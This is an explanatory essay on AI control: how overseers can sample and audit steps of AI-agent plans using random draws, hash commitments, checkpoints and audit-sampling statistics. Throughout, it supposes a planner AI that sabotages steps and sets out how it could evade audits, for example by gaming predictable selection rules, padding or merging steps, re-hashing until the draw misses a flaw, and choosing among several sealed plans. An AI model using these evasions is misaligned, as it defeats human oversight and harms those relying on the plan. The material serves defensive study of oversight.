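# Choosing which steps of an AI-generated plan to audit

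## The overseer's problem and what counts as solving it

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes a goal, divides it into steps and carries them out with software tools. Many agents first write a plan, such as a list of code changes or the stages of an experiment, which a reviewer must approve or reject. A reviewer can read all of a short plan. But if a plan has several hundred steps and each would take an expert an hour to check, the reviewer can examine only a few closely and has to trust the rest. Choosing which steps to check is difficult, and it gets harder if the AI system that wrote the plan may have sabotaged some of them.

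### Why plans outgrow their reviewers

The overseer's main difficulty is usually the number of steps in the plan. Given enough time, a competent engineer could tell whether almost any single code change is sound, even without knowing the best possible change. But no overseer can spend that long on every change. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand.

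Even trivial tasks produce long logs. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), describes a much larger case, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equation, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. Around 10,000 agents produced 130 billion tokens (word fragments) in 88 hours, which one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Nobody had to read it all, because a computer could verify the result, but most plans have no such checker. Based on disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside these companies.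 At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 session records a week, and people read about 50.

One alternative is to have a person glance at everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission to run a command or take some other action. In a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters swapped one request in each session for a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the testers were not working on their own code and Anthropic was making a case for replacing the requests with an automated check. Those caveats explain the decline within a session less easily. The decline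 fits the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

Users seem to review more carefully when they have less to review. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of single requests, though a user may reject a plan only because they wanted something else.

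Experienced people ration their attention anyway. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found that they settle for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, so the sample is narrow. But the habit amounts to an informal rule about what to skip, and anyone who knows the rule can tell where reviewers won't look for flaws.

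### The terms, and an example in numbers

The *overseer* is the person or weaker, trusted AI system that must approve or reject the plan but can examine only part of it. The *planner* is the AI system that wrote the plan. A *step* is the smallest part of the plan that the overseer selects and examines as a unit. *Sabotage* is a flaw in one or more steps that is intended to cause harm or failure.

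An *audit* is a close examination of one chosen step, including the explanation and evidence the planner gives for it. It normally begins with an *explanation request*, a demand that the planner justify the step in enough detail for the overseer to check it. Clicking "approve" on a command is not an audit in this sense.

The *audit budget* is the number of steps the overseer can audit. If the auditor is an AI system, the budget may be a number of calls to it, as in *BRA-Audit* (2026), a method for runs in which several agents work together. Auditing only at the end of such a run means checking a long record and may force the agents to redo a lot of work, while auditing every exchange takes too many calls. The *selection rule* is the procedure, usually partly random, for choosing which steps to audit.

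A small example lets us compare selection rules. A plan has 40 steps, and the overseer can audit five. The overseer has flagged eight steps as serious, and sabotaging any one of them does 10 points of harm, in arbitrary units. Sabotaging any of the other 32, which are ordinary, does 5 points. Serious steps are therefore a fifth of the plan but account for a third of the harm at stake, 80 points out of 240. The flags show how much harm a step could do if sabotaged, but give no information about whether it has been. In the standard case, the planner has sabotaged two steps, for a total of 10 to 20 points of harm depending on which steps they are.

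Three probabilities describe how well the overseer does. The *hit probability* is the chance that at least one sabotaged step is among those selected. The *recognition rate* is the chance that the overseer sees the flaw when auditing a sabotaged step. The *catch probability* is the chance that both happen. When the planner has sabotaged exactly one step,

catch probability = hit probability × recognition rate.

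If the overseer draws five of the 40 steps uniformly at random, the chance of drawing a single sabotaged step is 5/40, or 12.5%. An overseer who recognises 80% of flaws then has a 12.5% × 80% = 10% chance of catching the sabotage. With two sabotaged steps, multiplying the chance of drawing at least one by 80% gives a slightly low estimate, because the overseer may draw both and have a second chance to see a flaw.

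An overseer who skimmed all 40 steps and recognised 13.6% of flaws, as testers did in the Anthropic study, would catch a lone sabotaged step slightly more often than one who audited five random steps and never missed a flaw. This comparison overstates how well skimming works, because the study's testers faced a plainly dangerous command, while a competent saboteur would make the step look routine. Still, careful audits of a small random sample catch very little by themselves. The overseer needs a selection rule that catches more flaws than random selection, or a reason to value audits beyond the flaws they catch.

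### Where bad steps come from

How far a selection rule can beat the even draw depends on how the bad steps got into the plan.

Many errors will be accidental. Passi and Singh watched a biology laboratory test agents on data about fruit flies. One agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off, which meant computing an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the allowed tolerance and passed the output check. The team found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Nobody had planted it or tried to hide it from the auditors. Such errors are probably more common where the task is hard or the instructions are vague, so an overseer with a record of past mistakes can aim audits where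 they tend to occur.

In *blind sabotage*, the saboteur does not know the selection rule. Unlike with an honest mistake, the saboteur has tried to make the flawed step look sound, so a record of honest mistakes is a poor guide to finding it. But the saboteur cannot move the flaw to dodge audits it knows nothing about. If it is equally likely to put a flaw in any step, every rule that audits five different steps has the same 12.5% chance of hitting a single flaw. Aiming all five audits at serious steps therefore does not lower the chance of detection, and each hit prevents more harm. If the saboteur prefers serious steps, aiming there also raises the chance of a hit.

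The saboteur may be someone other than the planner. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the Anthropic study, distinguishes agents that do damage by accident from *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. An outsider who planted such instructions months earlier may know nothing about how the overseer chooses steps, while one who has read a published audit policy knows a good deal about it.

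That second outsider is close to the hardest case, the *adaptive adversary*, a planner that uses what it knows about the selection rule to decide where to place its sabotage. It can do this without knowing which steps the overseer will draw this time, as long as it knows, for example, that the overseer always audits the longest steps or never audits code that passes its tests. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a design for long-lived personal AI agents in which a scheduler randomises its checks, on the ground that a predictable audit is equivalent to none if the agent games the rule. This slightly overstates the problem, because a predictable audit still deters such an agent from sabotaging the steps it covers, which is useful if those are the steps where sabotage would do the most damage.

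An overseer will rarely know which of these cases applies. Bodkin and colleagues list both misunderstood requirements and faked tests among the problems that researchers miss when they do not read AI output carefully, and an overseer who finds a flaw in an audit may not be able to tell whether it was intentional.

### What the overseer may want

The simplest aim is detection, which means making the catch probability as high as possible. This matters most to an overseer who wants to know whether a planner can be trusted at all, since a single confirmed case of sabotage may be enough to show that it can't.

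Another aim is to deter the planner from tampering with the plan. Deterrence depends as much on the consequences of being caught as on the probability, and it works only on a planner that knows about the audits and has something to lose. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose rely partly on deterrence. Independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of such a meeting to make staff more careful, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more. That experiment studied people, and an AI planner may or may not respond in the same way.

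Deterrence can also fail for every agent at once. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses agents who may misreport their type to an auditor with a fixed budget. Below a certain budget, every agent reports the highest type, whether or not it is true. The auditor then does best to audit only those reports, which limits its losses but does not secure general honesty.

Limiting the harm that gets through is a separate aim from detecting flaws, and the two can conflict. Suppose the planner in the example knows the selection rule, sabotages one step to cause as much expected harm as possible, and faces no penalty if caught. Suppose too that the overseer recognises every flaw an audit reaches and can then prevent the harm. If the overseer draws five steps at random from all 40, the planner does best to sabotage a serious step. The overseer catches the flaw 12.5% of the time, and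 the expected harm is 8.75 points. If the overseer draws all five from the eight serious steps, a flaw in one of those would survive only three times in eight, for an expected harm of 3.75 points. The planner therefore sabotages an ordinary step instead and does 5 points of harm with certainty. The second rule never catches the flaw but lets less harm through, so an overseer who compared the rules by their catches would choose the one that allows more harm.

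### Older versions of the problem

Researchers and practitioners in several fields worked on parts of this problem before it came up in AI. Financial auditors test a sample of a company's transactions and draw a conclusion about the rest. Game theorists working on arms control studied how an inspector with only a few visits should spread them when the other side may cheat and knows how inspectors think. In the 1980s, computer scientists introduced interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier asks random questions of a powerful prover it does not trust, and a false claim is unlikely to survive. The explanation request resembles those questions, but it does not automatically carry the same guarantee. That guarantee depends on mathematical structure that makes a false claim very likely to fail under random questions, whereas a plan with one sabotaged step may be sound in the other 39.

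The most similar proposal in AI safety is process-based supervision. The AI thinks in a closed environment, where it cannot send messages or act on the world, and then proposes one next step. Usually the step goes ahead, but in a small, random fraction of cases, people pause the run and study the step before anyone carries it out, perhaps comparing it with alternatives the AI could have proposed. Their verdict becomes a training signal that applies only to the thinking the AI did since the previous step, so training never rewards the AI for real-world results. If an AI got better results by improperly gaining a little money or influence, ordinary training on results could reinforce the habit without anyone noticing. Process-based supervision aims to prevent this.

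The proposal has well-known gaps. The AI's reasoning between proposed steps can stay entirely opaque, so an auditor sees what the AI proposes but may learn little about why. Training on auditors' verdicts also rewards steps and explanations that look better than they are. Defenders accept this but answer that an AI skilled at pleasing auditors is much less dangerous than one that habitually grabs power. The method does little to prevent an AI from behaving well throughout training and turning on its overseers later.

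Random audits also don't have to be as reliable in training as they do when an overseer is approving a single plan. If they miss a bad step in training, only one correction is lost, and later audits of similar steps can make up for it. But an overseer who approves a plan containing a sabotaged step suffers the harm.

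## Dividing the plan into steps and fixing it before the draw

The plan in the example came divided into 40 steps of equal size. Real plans are documents, sets of code changes or long logs, so somebody has to decide where each step ends, and that decision affects what an audit can find. The timing of the draw also matters, because a planner that can still edit the plan after learning which steps the overseer will audit can clean up those steps.

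### How large a step should be

A large step takes longer to check, and a flaw in it is easier to miss. A small step is quick to check, but the auditor may lack the context to judge it. For example, a command that deletes a folder might be routine cleanup or destroy the only copy of something, and the auditor can't tell which from the command alone.

If the overseer draws steps at random, their size has little effect on the chance of catching a single sabotaged step. Suppose the overseer merges the 40 steps into eight blocks of five, and a block takes as long to audit as five single steps. The budget then covers one block, which has a 1/8, or 12.5%, chance of containing the sabotaged step, the same as with five single steps. But blocks help a planner that knows the boundaries and wants to plant two flaws. Auditing five separate steps would catch at least one of two flawed steps 23.7% of the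 time, but if both flaws are in the same block, auditing one block would catch them only 12.5% of the time. Small steps are therefore somewhat safer, provided the auditor can still understand them.

A few earlier steps may be enough context for judging a step. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of rogue agents, on runs of 3 to 20 steps. The judge caught 58% of violations when given only the current step, 62% when also given the previous five, and 60% when given the whole history. These differences are small, but *StepShield* found the same pattern in how early the judge caught violations, and attributes the decline with the whole history to irrelevant early steps. *Traj-CoA* (2025) similarly found that chunks of 8,000 tokens worked better than chunks of 2,000 or 16,000 for predicting lung cancer from long patient records. That task has little to do with sabotage, so the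 exact sizes probably don't carry over.

The obvious compromise is to keep the audited step small and give the auditor some of the surrounding context. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) does this when searching long agent runs for the step that caused a failure. It divides each run into segments of at most 80 steps, and each segment after the first begins by repeating up to five steps from the previous one. Where the cuts fall also matters. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that naive cuts separate an agent's action from its result, and looks for safe places to cut between a minimum and a maximum length.

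Another option is to divide the plan at actions that have outside consequences. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) forms a unit each time an agent is about to take such an action, such as sending information to a user or an outside party. The auditor examines the action and the recorded history leading up to it. This suits an overseer who worries more about harm than about errors, since a flaw that never affects an outside action usually does little damage. However, some units will have a very long history.

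### Who makes the cuts

The planner should not decide where the steps begin and end. Suppose it has sabotaged one step of the 40 and splits each of the other 39 in two. The plan now has 79 steps, and five random audits include the flawed one 6.3% of the time instead of 12.5%. The planner could also merge the flawed step with 19 honest ones, which leaves 21 steps. The overseer would then draw the merged step 23.8% of the time, but an auditor with time to read only a twentieth of it would reach the flaw in about 1.2% of all draws.

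Models have learned both tricks in training without being told to. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a mathematics model with rewards from a second model that graded its steps. When the reward depended partly on the share of steps graded correct, the model broke simple operations into many trivial ones. Under a different formula, it put its whole solution into a single step, which could then score one out of one. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a formula that penalised longer lists of steps also led a model to write one enormous step. Neither case involved sabotage, but a planner trained on the results of audits would be under much the same pressure.

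*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a protocol for checking whether a company that sells access to a language model really ran the agreed model. The auditor's software works out for itself how the computation should divide into chunks, and rejects a record that doesn't match. This is easy for a neural network because both sides know its layers in advance. For a plan written in prose or code, the overseer needs a general rule, such as one step per changed file or outside action, with a limit on length. A planner that knows the rule can still pad the plan with harmless files, so the overseer should also be willing to send back a plan that is much longer than the task needs.

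### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Suppose step 12 of a data analysis silently drops a third of the records, and step 13 correctly averages the rest. An auditor who examines step 13 alone and takes its input as given will pass it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines the critical error in a failed run as the earliest step where a correct action, followed by correct work from there on, would have turned the failure into a success. Here that is step 12, even though the wrong number first appears in step 13.

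Whether drawing step 13 exposes the flaw depends on how far back the auditor checks. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) analyze this in *REPLAYAUDIT* for outsourced fine-tuning, in which a client pays an untrusted provider to train an existing language model further on the client's data. Each training step starts from the state the previous one left behind. An auditor who recomputes one step from the recorded state before it will reject that step only if the provider cheated on it. If the auditor instead recomputes every step from the last saved checkpoint through the chosen one, they will reject the chosen step if the provider cheated on any of them.

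In the example, suppose the planner saves a checkpoint after every fifth step and the flaw is in step 12. If the overseer checks only the steps drawn, the chance of finding the flaw is 12.5%, because step 12 itself must be drawn. The chance rises to 42.7% if the overseer checks every step from the last checkpoint through the drawn step, since drawing step 12, 13, 14 or 15 then finds the flaw. But each draw now means checking three steps on average, or 15 steps for five draws. Fifteen single-step audits would have found the flaw 37.5% of the time, so most of the improvement comes from the extra work.

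Checkpoints also make a flaw in the step just before them harder to catch. If the planner puts its flaw in step 15, a check of step 16 starts from a checkpoint that already contains the damage, so the check finds nothing wrong. Only a draw of step 15 exposes the flaw, so the chance of catching it drops back to 12.5%, for three times the work. Xia and colleagues' verifier incidentally reduces this problem. When it draws the first step after a checkpoint, it also recomputes the previous stretch to verify a number recorded there. Under that rule, a draw of either step 15 or step 16 would expose the flaw, and the chance would be 23.7%.

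More frequent checkpoints shorten the stretches but require more storage. For a 200-step training run with ten draws, Xia and colleagues estimate that the auditor must recompute about 28 steps with a checkpoint every five steps and about 86 with one every 20.

A step in a plan often depends on more than the step just before it. Step 30 may use results from steps 4 and 17, and an overseer usually can't rerun the plan from a checkpoint. The overseer can instead have the planner list every step's inputs, then audit the chosen step together with the steps that produced its inputs. If that takes too much work, the overseer can audit the step alone but should not count its inputs as checked.

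### Harm that no single step contains

A plan can be harmful even when every step is sound. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that buys office supplies. It may not spend more than $100 on one purchase without approval, or more than $250 in a day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each is within the purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Checking single purchases more accurately would not catch this, because the violation appears only in the total.

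Their other examples come from commercial insurance. In one, an account with more than $250,000 of recent losses must go to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes the check. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which brings the total to $285,000, but nobody checks again. Here the overseer needs to apply the rule to the final total.

In another example, an account with three or more serious exceptions must go to a more senior person. The system finds four. One component then corrects an address, another removes an apparent duplicate claim, and a third decides that a discrepancy is too small to matter. Each does its own job, but together they reduce the count to one, so the account never reaches the senior person. The overseer can't find the problem by looking for a faulty step, because the component that takes the count below three is whichever one runs second.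 The overseer has to recount from the original evidence.

Summaries can cause the same problem. Kurady and colleagues describe a file that starts with five facts relevant to the decision and passes through several summaries, each faithful to the one before. The human reviewer sees only one of the five facts and approves an account that the full file would not have supported. So an auditor should get the original material, not only the planner's summary of it.

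Kurady and colleagues constructed these cases and did not measure how often they occur in practice. They also assume that nobody intends harm, but a saboteur could use the same structure deliberately. Suppose three of the 40 steps each grant a modest permission, and together they let a program copy out a customer database. An audit of five randomly chosen steps would include all three about once in a thousand plans. Even then, an auditor who examined them one at a time might approve each one.

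Making the steps larger doesn't solve this, because the three permissions could be anywhere in the plan. Adding a few checks of the whole plan works better, such as total spending, everyone who receives data, and the permissions in force at the end. A program can often collect these from every step easily, without using up the audit budget. But someone has to think of the right total or list beforehand.

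In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a more flexible version. One model reads an agent's log and writes a short factual account of it, called a ledger, without being shown the rules that will be checked. A second model later checks the rules using only the ledger. On rules that depended on several facts at once, a model reading ledgers scored 0.777, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.706 with the full logs, and a larger model scored 0.713 with them. Most of the improvement over the same model came from one rule, which forbade emails to anyone the user had not mentioned. In other tests, which involved counting orders and adding up charges, the larger model with the full logs did better than the ledger reader, though ordinary code seems safer for sums.

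The ledgers were useful when they kept recipients, amounts and file names, but they sometimes omitted evidence in long outputs or message text. An overseer should therefore keep the raw records as well. Kurady and colleagues point out that no later check can recover evidence that a step set aside and then deleted.

### Seal, draw, open, check

Once the overseer has settled the steps, the plan has to stay fixed during the audit. The usual method uses a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file that has the same hash. A planner that hands over the hash of a step therefore commits itself to that step before showing it.

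The planner first seals the plan by handing over hashes of all the steps and their supporting records. The overseer then draws some steps at random, and the planner opens them by handing over their full records. The overseer confirms that the records match the hashes, then checks whether the steps are sound.

A *Merkle tree* lets one hash represent the whole plan. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) defines it as a tree whose bottom row holds the hashes of the pieces of data, and each entry above that row is the hash of the two entries below it. The single hash at the top is the *root*. To show that a step was in the sealed plan, the planner supplies the step and the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. The overseer can then recompute the root from the step and these hashes. A 40-step plan requires at most six of them.

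The idea comes from research on distributed computing. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Mironov, 2001) addressed projects that spread a large computation over many strangers' computers, where paid participants might claim credit for work they had not done. In 2004, Du and colleagues proposed committing to all the results with a Merkle tree and then checking a random sample. *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery* (Murugesan and Du) illustrates the scheme with a buyer who pays for scores on 100 million ways of fitting two molecules together, gets back only the best 100, and needs to tell whether the seller computed the rest. In one test with about 10 billion scores, the buyer checked 1,000 and received 0.53 megabytes of data, compared with 20 gigabytes for sampling without the tree.

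Xia and colleagues' protocol applies this to fine-tuning. Before training, the client and the provider agree on the starting model, the data, the settings and the rule for choosing which steps to audit. During training, the provider records every step. Each record includes hashes of the model's state before and after the step and of the data used, along with reported measurements of training progress. The provider hashes each record together with a random string, so nobody can work out the contents by guessing. Each record also includes a hash derived from the previous one, so the provider can't reorder the steps later. At regular intervals, the provider saves a full checkpoint.

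When training ends, the provider seals the run with the last hash in the chain, the Merkle root and a hash of the finished model. The auditor acknowledges receipt before taking the next random number from drand, a public service that publishes them on a schedule, and combines that number with the last hash in the chain to draw the steps. For each step, the provider must hand over the preceding checkpoint, the data and the records in between. The auditor recomputes the stretch from the checkpoint to the step and requires an exact match. A missing record counts as a failed audit, but a fault in the auditor's own software makes the result inconclusive. Xia and colleagues' main prototype drew random numbers locally after the seal instead of using the public service, which is enough if the client trusts the auditor's machine.

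A 40-page plan doesn't need most of this machinery. The overseer can keep a copy and draw the steps with dice. Hashes are useful when the supporting records are too large to hand over in full, when the planner keeps most of them private, or when the overseer must later convince someone else that nobody changed the plan.

### When the draw fails

If the draw comes before the plan is fixed, the planner can make the five chosen steps flawless and put its sabotage in the others. It can also skip work until someone asks about it. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) explains how a Merkle root prevents a contractor from delaying work this way, since an answer computed after the question arrives won't match the root the contractor has already handed over.

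The planner must also be unable to predict the draw. If the draw is computed from the sealed plan's own hash, nobody needs to supply a random number, but the planner can calculate the result before it submits the plan. If the draw would include the sabotaged step, the planner can change an irrelevant detail to get a new hash and try again. Lim and Yong carried out this attack on records from GPT-2, a small language model, and each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. In the 40-step example, a draw misses a single flaw 87.5% of the time, so the planner would need 1.14 attempts on average. The auditor would then miss the flaw, however carefully they examined the five selected steps.

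A truly random number doesn't help if the planner can choose among several sealed plans. Suppose it seals three versions, each with one flaw, and the overseer's system makes a separate draw for each. At least one version has a 99.8% chance of escaping detection, and the planner submits that one. Lim and Yong therefore require the auditor to accept exactly one sealed record for each request before the random number exists. Retries must stay tied to the original request. Otherwise, the planner could report a crash after an unfavorable draw and start again with a new one. The planner also must not be able to choose which published random number applies.

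### What sealing leaves open

Sealing prevents the planner from changing a record later, but the record may already be false. Lim and Yong call sealing "a commitment step, not a correctness proof". In fine-tuning, the auditor can detect false reports by recomputing the selected stretches. Xia and colleagues' verifier did this in a test run with planted false reports. For a step in a plan, an overseer usually has no exact calculation to repeat. A sealed file of test results shows what the planner wrote down before the draw, but the overseer still has to run the tests to check them. The planner may also have made up its reasoning before sealing it.

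An accurate record can also describe something harmful. If the data that the client and provider agreed on contains examples that will corrupt the model, honest training on that data will pass every recomputation. Xia and colleagues' protocol does not try to catch such cases.

Sealing also doesn't make the planner carry out the plan it submitted. Lim and Yong note a similar limit in their own protocol, where a valid proof about a replayed computation is not evidence that the original computation took place. For code, the overseer can solve much of this problem by running only files whose hashes match those of the approved files. That doesn't work for a step such as "fix whatever tests fail", because its content doesn't exist yet when the overseer approves the plan. Such steps need a check during the run, like the one in *Blocking at the Boundary*, where the auditor sees each outside action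 before it happens and can stop it.

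## Random spot checks and what a clean result shows

Once the planner has sealed the plan, the overseer can draw steps at random, giving each the same chance. The overseer doesn't have to judge which steps look suspicious and can work out exactly how often this method succeeds.

### The chance of drawing a bad step

Suppose a plan has N steps, k of them sabotaged, and the overseer audits s. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m things from n. There are C(N, s) possible samples, all equally likely, and C(N − k, s) of them avoid every sabotaged step. Therefore

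hit probability = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s).

The formula comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws that never pick the same item twice. With five audits of a 40-step plan, there are 658,008 possible samples. If two steps are bad, 501,942 samples miss both, so the chance of catching at least one is 23.7%. Taking the draws one at a time gives the same answer. The first draw misses with probability 38/40, the next with 37/39, and so on to 34/36. Multiplying these gives a 76.3% chance of missing both.

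| Sabotaged steps (of 40) | Hit probability with five audits | Audits needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 36 |
| 2 | 23.7% | 27 |
| 3 | 33.8% | 21 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 14 |
| 10 | 78.3% | 8 |

Small random samples work well against a planner that gets a quarter of its steps wrong, but badly against one that plants only one or two flaws. If a plan has a single flaw, the chance that the sample includes it equals the fraction of steps the overseer audits, so a 90% chance requires auditing 90% of the steps.

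A fixed number of random checks is less likely to hit a bad step in a longer plan, because a saboteur doesn't need more flaws to do the same damage. If the plan grows to 400 steps and still contains two bad ones, five audits have only a 2.5% chance of hitting at least one. Xia and colleagues apply the same formula to a 200-step training run with ten checks. The chance of a hit is 5% if one step is bad, 22.8% if five are and 40.9% if ten are.

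Sometimes the overseer sees steps only one at a time, as they run. It can then audit each step independently with probability p, which gives it a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of auditing at least one of k bad steps. If p is one in eight and there are two bad steps, that chance is 23.4%, almost the same as when drawing five steps from a complete list. The number of audits varies around five, so the overseer needs to be able to do more than five.

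### What the planner can and can't gain from placement

The formula doesn't depend on where the flaws are. Any two steps, wherever they are in the plan, are both absent from exactly 501,942 samples. Even a planner given the full rule can't put the flaws where they are less likely to be sampled, provided it must choose their positions before the draw and can't predict the result.

The planner can still aim for serious steps and choose how many to sabotage. Suppose the overseer recognises every flaw in the steps it checks and rejects the whole plan if it finds one, and the planner faces no further penalty. The average harm then rises from 8.75 points with one sabotaged serious step to 15.3 with two and 25.4 with six. Beyond six, the extra risk of discovery outweighs the extra harm. A planner that loses more by getting caught would sabotage fewer steps.

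The protection against clever placement depends on a properly random draw. Auditors often use *systematic selection* instead, in which they pick a random starting point and then take steps at a fixed interval, such as every eighth step. Each step still has a 12.5% chance of being checked. But if the planner sabotages steps 4 and 12, the same starting point selects both, and the chance of hitting at least one falls from 23.7% to 12.5%. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit sampling, tells auditors to check that the interval doesn't match a pattern in the data, which a planner sabotaging the plan could create deliberately.

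Picking steps by hand is weaker still. Auditors call this *haphazard selection*, and IAASA warns against habits such as skipping items that are hard to locate or avoiding the first and last entries on a page. In 2023 the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, reviewed seven large firms and found several audits where the team had chosen items haphazardly but recorded the selection as random. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* recommends random selection wherever it is feasible, and it nearly always is for a numbered list of steps.

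### When the overseer misses the flaw

So far we have assumed that the overseer recognises every bad step it draws. If it recognises each one only 60% of the time, its chance of catching sabotage in a plan with two flaws falls from 23.7% to about 14.5%. It has a 22.4% chance of drawing exactly one flaw, and then catches the sabotage 60% of the time. It has a 1.3% chance of drawing both, and then catches the sabotage 84% of the time because it has two chances to notice.

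More audits can't fully make up for poor recognition. An overseer who audited all 40 steps at this recognition rate would still miss a lone flaw 40% of the time and would miss both of two flaws 16% of the time. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public company auditors, calls this *nonsampling risk*. An auditor may examine every document and still fail to recognise the errors in them. The standard holds that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That may be reasonable for comparing an invoice with a ledger, but it is much harder to believe for a step that a capable planner has written to look right.

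The overseer therefore has to divide its time between auditing more steps and auditing each one more carefully. If the plan has one flaw, five careful audits that each recognise 60% of flaws in the steps they examine have a 7.5% chance of catching it. Ten hurried audits would do better if they recognised 35% of flaws (an 8.75% chance), but worse if they recognised only 25% (6.25%).

The 14.5% figure also assumes that the overseer's chances of noticing each of the two flaws are independent. If both flaws depend on the same trick and the overseer doesn't know it, drawing both flawed steps helps no more than drawing one.

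### When the same planner sabotages many plans

A weak check can still catch a persistent saboteur. If a planner puts two flaws in every plan and each check has a 14.5% chance of exposing the planner, the overseer has a better-than-even chance of catching it within five plans and a 90% chance within 15. This is especially useful if many copies of one AI system write plans, since catching one is evidence against all of them.

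But on average nearly six sabotaged plans get through before the first catch. If each does only a little damage, the overseer may be able to absorb it and repair some of it later. If one success would be disastrous, the relevant figure is the chance that the first sabotaged plan gets through, which is 85.5%.

The count also includes only sabotaged plans. A planner that behaves well 99 times and sabotages the hundredth plan has a 14.5% chance of being caught, however many steps the overseer audited in the first 99. The chance of catching a planner that sabotages repeatedly may also grow more slowly than the formula suggests. Suppose the 60% recognition rate means that the overseer always recognises six kinds of flaw in ten and never the other four. A planner that picks one kind at random and sticks to it then has a 40% chance of never getting caught.

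### What financial auditors want from a sample

Financial auditors have used samples for decades, and the PCAOB's sampling standard took effect in 1983. They usually want to know whether the total error in an account is small enough to accept, which is a different question from the overseer's.

Auditors first set a limit on how much error they can accept. For an account, this limit is the *tolerable misstatement*, the most error, in money, that the account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong when combined with other errors. For a control, such as a manager's sign-off on each payment, it is the *tolerable rate of deviation*, the share of payments that could lack a sign-off before the auditor stopped relying on the control.

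The sample size then depends on how confident the auditor wants to be that the true figure is within the limit. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which US government auditors use, gives a sample of 45 items for a 5% tolerable rate, 90% confidence and no expected deviations. If 5% of payments lacked a sign-off, a sample of 45 would contain at least one of them about 90% of the time (the hit probability), so an auditor who finds none has some reason to think the rate is lower. The manual's sizes for 80% and 95% confidence are 32 and 58. At 90% confidence, an auditor has to test 78 items to be able to accept one deviation, and 105 to accept two.

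These sample sizes look small because the errors they are meant to find are numerous. GAO's tables assume more than 5,000 items. Among 5,000 payments, a 5% error rate means 250 bad ones. A sample of 45 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them, but if there were only one bad payment, the chance would be 0.9%. In the 40-step plan, a 5% error rate means two bad steps, and a 90% chance of including at least one takes 27 audits, about two-thirds of the plan. According to IAASA's standard, sampling small populations is often less efficient than other ways of gathering evidence.

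When an auditor finds errors in a sample, they have to *project* them, meaning estimate the total error in the whole list. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor tests 50 items, every twentieth in a list of 1,000, and finds overstatements of $3,000. The projected total is 20 times that, or $60,000. The auditor compares this with the tolerable misstatement and allows a margin, because even when the projection is just under that limit, there is a high risk that the true figure is over it.

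Projection assumes that the errors outside the sample resemble the errors in it. That is reasonable for a clerk who keeps misreading invoices, but less so for a planner that sabotages deliberately. If the overseer finds one bad step among five, projection estimates eight in the 40-step plan, though the planner may have planted only one. The overseer has learned that the planner is willing to sabotage, and the estimate adds little to that. The PCAOB similarly notes that discovering fraud ordinarily requires auditors to consider its implications more broadly than discovering an error does.

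### Accounting rules that carry over to plans

Some of the auditors' rules for handling results are still useful to an overseer, including those for discounting an error. An auditor may leave an error out of the projection if it is an *anomaly*, a one-off that doesn't represent the rest. IAASA expects this to be extremely rare and requires auditors to do extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the error is an anomaly. GAO requires them to test for the same type of error elsewhere and to get the audit director's approval. An overseer should be at least as strict when a planner describes a bad step as an isolated slip.

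Missing evidence counts against the audited party, as it does in Xia and colleagues' protocol. If the documents for a selected item are missing and there is no suitable alternative test, IAASA requires the auditor to treat the item as an error. GAO also wants auditors to consider whether the reason the documents are missing suggests fraud.

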